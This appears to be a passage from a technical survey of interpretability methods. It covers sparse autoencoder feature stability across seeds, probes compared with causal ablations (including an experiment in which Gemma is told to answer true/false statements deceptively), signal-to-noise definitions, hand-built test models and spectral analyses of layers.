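Here $d_i$ is the unit-length direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is the feature's strength in this vector, and $e$ is the error. Most strengths are zero. (Many autoencoders also add a constant vector, which we omit here.) In the standard version, training minimises the squared length of the error plus a penalty on the strengths. Researchers then name each feature after the texts in which it is strong. A transcoder works similarly but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe what the MLP does and not only what a vector contains.

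This sum gives the norm some content. Multiplying it by itself produces one term for each pair of features, and pairing a feature with itself gives its squared strength:

$$\Big\|\sum_i f_i d_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i f_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} f_i f_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The squared norm of the whole vector also includes the squared norm of $e$ and twice its dot product with the sum. Suppose a vector contains "plural", in the direction (1,0), with strength 3, and "past tense" with strength 2. Its length depends on how much the two directions overlap:

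| Direction of "past tense" | Vector | Strengths | Overlap | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (4.2, 1.6) | 13 | 7.2 | 20.2 |
| (0, 1) | (3, 2) | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | (1.8, 1.6) | 13 | −7.2 | 5.8 |

The same two features at the same strengths can give norms of 4.5, 3.6 or 2.4, depending on the angle between their directions. A longer vector may therefore have more features, stronger features, or features whose directions overlap.

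A dot product between two vectors splits up in the same way. If the other vector has feature strengths $g_j$, the dot product is the sum of $f_i g_j (d_i \cdot d_j)$ over all pairs of features, plus error terms. With an autoencoder trained on head outputs, researchers could divide an entry in a context similarity matrix into named parts and see, for example, whether two occurrences of "airport" match because of their meaning or their position.

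The division isn't unique, however, because it depends on which directions the autoencoder learned. If it had learned (1,0) and (0,1), the same vector (4.2, 1.6) would be 4.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second, which gives squared strengths of 17.64 and 2.56 and no overlap.

### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that changing only the random seed changes which features an autoencoder learns. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. TopK autoencoders, which allow a fixed number of features per vector, varied more between seeds than an older type trained with a penalty on feature strengths. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the vectors, not as a complete list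 of what the model uses.

The percentage depends on what counts as the same feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes the method, which pairs up the features of two runs and requires a cosine above 0.7 for both the direction that detects a feature and the direction that writes it. This allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be much further apart, but two features that meet the threshold can still have somewhat different meanings.

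*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the disagreement between seeds matters less than one would expect from the percentage. Stable features, which recur across seeds, account for most of what autoencoders reconstruct and most of the effect on the model's predictions. Unstable features have little effect individually, and most respond to rare details of spelling or form. In tests on artificial data with known features, autoencoders found the right subspace for features that occupied several dimensions, but divided it differently with each seed.

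For example, one run might learn features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in a plane, and another might learn features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees in the same plane. The closest pairs have a cosine of 0.5, so none of them count as shared, although both sets of features span the same plane. Comparing planes, or larger subspaces, would show the agreement that comparing single features misses.

Stable features can still leave out part of the vector. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.89 between the original vectors and an autoencoder's reconstructions, with a normalised error of 0.21. It also cites studies in which sparse features controlled a model less effectively than features trained on labels, and did not consistently improve on ordinary probes. A transcoder needs a further check, because it may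 predict an MLP's output correctly on ordinary text but respond differently from the MLP to an unusual change in the input.

### Removing a direction to see whether the model uses it

Tiwari and colleagues combined a probe, an autoencoder and an intervention. They asked Gemma whether factual statements were true and instructed it to answer deceptively. They then ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features in two ways: by alignment with the probe's weight vector $w$, computed as $w \cdot d_i$, and by how strongly a small change in each feature affects the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 (11%) in common, though chance would give about 2.

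They then subtracted sets of features from the stream, $\tilde{h} = h - \sum f_i d_i$, and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

| Features removed | Main experiment | Five seeds | New statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13–27% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6.1% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The model kept answering "True" or "False", so the intervention had not simply broken it. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe shifted the probe's output by 24% but changed fewer answers. A probe's weights therefore don't reliably show what the model uses.

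The size of the gap is less certain. The researchers chose the shared features partly because the answer was sensitive to them, so one would expect removing them to flip more answers. On statements not used in the ranking, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%, a much smaller gap than the headline 27% and 6%.

It is also unclear what these features represent. In a run on 800 statements, removing 16 of the features changed the model's answer from "True" to "False" 86 times and from "False" to "True" only 4 times, and the model did not become more accurate. The features could represent "this statement is true" or "answer with the word True". Asking the same questions with "A" and "B" as the possible answers would help distinguish these possibilities.

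Which components count as important for a prediction depends on whether we measure their contribution to its score or use interventions to test which are necessary or sufficient. Oskin counted single MLP units and single entries of attention heads in a 12-layer model for one predicted word. About 53 of them accounted for 90% of the net score that all such components gave the word. Removing 13 was enough to change the prediction, while keeping only 8 at that position and setting all the others there to zero was enough to preserve it.

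### Defining signal and noise

Halevi and colleagues want a signal-to-noise ratio for the vectors inside a transformer, but they give no formula. They describe noise as high similarities without evident linguistic sense, but this doesn't yet define it, because whether a similarity is noise depends on the task. The similarity between "war" and "government" in head 7 is noise if the task is to find repeated words, but it could help a model to recognise that a text is about politics.

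Researchers must first choose a task, such as telling singular from plural, and a set of texts that represents it. They must also choose a reader, meaning the direction $y$ along which something downstream measures the vector. Variation at right angles to $y$ doesn't affect this measurement, however large it is.

One possible definition then compares the distance between the two groups' average readings with the spread inside each group:

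$$\text{SNR} = \frac{(y \cdot \mu_1 - y \cdot \mu_0)^2}{\text{average variance of } y \cdot h \text{ within a group}}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average vectors for plural and singular texts. Suppose a layer represents grammatical number as +3 for plural or −3 for singular, and tense as +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. Its vectors are (3,1), (3,−1), (−3,1) and (−3,−1). For the reader (1,1), the readings are 4, 2, −2 and −4. They average 3 for plural texts and −3 for singular ones, with a variance of 1 in each group, so the ratio for number is 36/1. Grouping the same readings by tense gives averages of 1 and −1, with a variance of 9 in each group, so the ratio for tense is 4/9.

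| Reader | Ratio for number | Ratio for tense |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 36 | 0.44 |
| (1,3) | 4 | 4 |
| (1,9) | 0.44 | 36 |

The vectors are the same in all six cells, so a statement such as "layer 6 has a signal-to-noise ratio of 4" is incomplete unless it specifies the task and the reader.

The model's own weights can supply the reader. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) describe a task as a weighted sum of the model's output scores, for example the score of "she" minus the score of "he". Let $n$ be a vector with 1 for "she", −1 for "he" and 0 for every other word. Ignoring the final normalisation, a head output $o$ changes this difference directly by

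$$o\,W_O^h W_U\,n = o \cdot y, \qquad y = W_O^h W_U\,n$$

Normalisation hardly changed the direction of $y$ in their tests: the cosine similarity between the versions with and without it was at least 0.998. The vector $y$ gives the head a direction with a known meaning, and its length shows how strongly a head output of a given size can influence this particular choice.

A ratio computed with this reader passes the invariance test, because changing the head's coordinates also changes $y$ and leaves every reading the same. Shuffling the labels and measuring an untrained copy would provide baselines.

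However, the ratio covers only the direct route from the head to the output. To include a later head, Dunefsky and Cohan also multiply by that head's matrices and hold its attention weights fixed. To include an MLP, they use a linear approximation. Oskin found that for components in the middle of a model, the reader should be expressed in the receiving layer's coordinates.

Researchers could instead use a probe to find the direction with the highest ratio, which would measure how clearly the best linear readout can separate singular from plural at that layer. Comparing this maximum with the ratio for the model's own readout would show how much of the available signal reaches the output by the chosen route. Nobody seems to have reported both ratios for every layer of a transformer.

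### Testing a measure on a known answer

In a trained language model, researchers usually can't check whether a measure has found the right content, because nobody knows the right content. A model that someone has built by hand avoids this problem. Suppose a layer writes number as ±1 in one entry and tense as ±5 in another, and the model's answer depends only on the number entry:

| Measure | Number | Tense |
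|---|---|---|
| Share of the contribution's squared norm | 4% | 96% |
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong answers after removing the entry | 50% | 0% |

The norm suggests the wrong property, the probe results don't distinguish between them, and the intervention shows which one the model uses. Hinostroza and colleagues' hand-built transformer provides the same kind of test for the cosine relevance score, since the layer with the lowest score determines every answer.

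Training a transformer on a known algorithm is more realistic but less certain, because the model may learn a different way to compute the same result. For example, in the list-sorting models of Urdshals and Urdshals, the two heads divided the range of numbers between them, though sorting doesn't require this. A measurement that doesn't match the textbook algorithm may therefore still correctly describe what the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data has known features but no algorithm, so researchers can use it to test an autoencoder's features but not how later layers use them.

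Another option is to add a component with a known function to a trained model. Oskin installed a new association in a single spare MLP unit, which moved the target word from rank 578 to rank 1 and raised the prediction error on other text by 0.25%. He also installed a head that marks a token and an MLP unit two layers later that detects the mark. He did this to edit the model, but the result could also serve as a test, since any measure intended to locate content should make it possible to find the new unit and identify what it does.

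His work also shows why a content score needs a check on the model's quality. One of his scores measures how well a unit's weights identify the inputs that activate it. The five successful training runs scored between 34 and 38, while the three failed runs scored between 41 and 49. The worst model scored highest. It had lost much of the variety in its vectors and so had less to describe.

### Spectral identifiability

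Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, look for a property of a layer that doesn't depend on the method used to find it. They treat depth as time. First they choose a list of functions of the stream, such as its position along certain directions, and collect their values in a vector $\Psi(h)$. They then fit matrices $A$ and $B$ that predict these values one layer later:

$$\Psi(h_{l+1}) \approx A\,\Psi(h_l) + B\,a_l$$

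Here $a_l$ is the output of the attention part, treated as an outside input. The spectrum is the set of eigenvalues of $A$. An eigenvalue of 1.1 means some combination of the functions grows by 10% in this layer, apart from the effect of attention.

Rewriting the functions in other coordinates doesn't change the eigenvalues of $A$. If one function doubles and another halves, $A$ has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With their sum and difference as coordinates instead, both diagonal entries become 1.25 and the other two become 0.75, but the eigenvalues are still 2 and 0.5.

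Dhor and Chen prove that, under certain conditions, the error in the estimated spectrum shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as much data should halve it. To test this, they fitted the spectrum on two separate halves of the data and measured the distance between the results. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the distance for the worst-matched eigenvalue shrank at the predicted rate, but the average and median distances across eigenvalues shrank more slowly. In GPT-2 small, four times as much data reduced the distance by a factor of only about 1.5.

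This is good evidence that the estimates are reproducible, but it doesn't establish that the spectrum is intrinsic to the model. The theorem applies to the layer together with the chosen functions, and it assumes that those functions can predict their own values one layer later. The functions didn't meet this assumption in the experiments, where their predictions had relative errors of 0.15 to 0.30. The spectrum also depends on how attention is treated. When Dhor and Chen removed the part of the attention output that the stream could predict, the spectrum moved by 5 to 9 times the distance between the spectra estimated from the two halves of the data. They call this the sharpest open question in their framework.

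Their prediction about norm growth concerns three models. After they added the logarithm of the stream's norm to the list of functions, the largest growing eigenvalue came close to the measured growth in a layer:

| Model | Eigenvalue | Measured growth | Error in the growth above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.137 | 1.111 | 23% too high |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.107 | 1.077 | 39% too high |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.291 | 1.326 | 11% too low |

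Dhor and Chen describe the agreement as within a few per cent, which is correct for the factors themselves. But a factor of 1 means no growth, and even that prediction would be only 7% off for Gemma. The last column is a fairer measure of how well the eigenvalue predicts growth, and it shows a rough match, although the three models are in the right order.

The reason for the match is also unclear. If a norm grows by 10% per layer, from 10 to 11 to 12.1, its logarithm rises by a constant amount, from 2.303 to 2.398 to 2.493. This constant increase corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1, whatever the growth rate. The norm itself would have an eigenvalue of 1.1, and so would the stream's position along any direction in which it grows at this rate. The match may therefore come from functions that were already on the list. Refitting the model without the logarithm and checking which functions make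 up the growing combination would settle this.

Dhor and Chen tested the content of the spectrum on a known circuit in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", and earlier research had identified the attention heads responsible. The combinations of functions that belong to the eigenvalues barely lined up with those heads. Removing the 8 most relevant combinations reduced the model's preference for the right name by 25%, compared with 60% for 8 principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance. The choice of combinations was also unstable, as the sets of 16 most relevant ones had an agreement of only 0.29 with new data.

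They also tested whether the spectrum can be used to recognise models of the same kind. All 36 comparisons between different model families came out as distinct, but so did all 9 comparisons between copies of Pythia-160M that differed only in their seed. The copies tended to be closer together than different families, so the distances contain some information, but a cut-off based on sampling error alone is too strict.

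In another experiment, Dhor and Chen made spectra more reproducible, but the features that researchers would name became less reproducible. They trained sparse autoencoders with an extra penalty that encouraged features to predict their own values in the next layer. At the best setting, the spectra from two halves of the data came 41% closer together, but the average similarity between the features of autoencoders trained with different seeds fell from 0.53 to 0.43.
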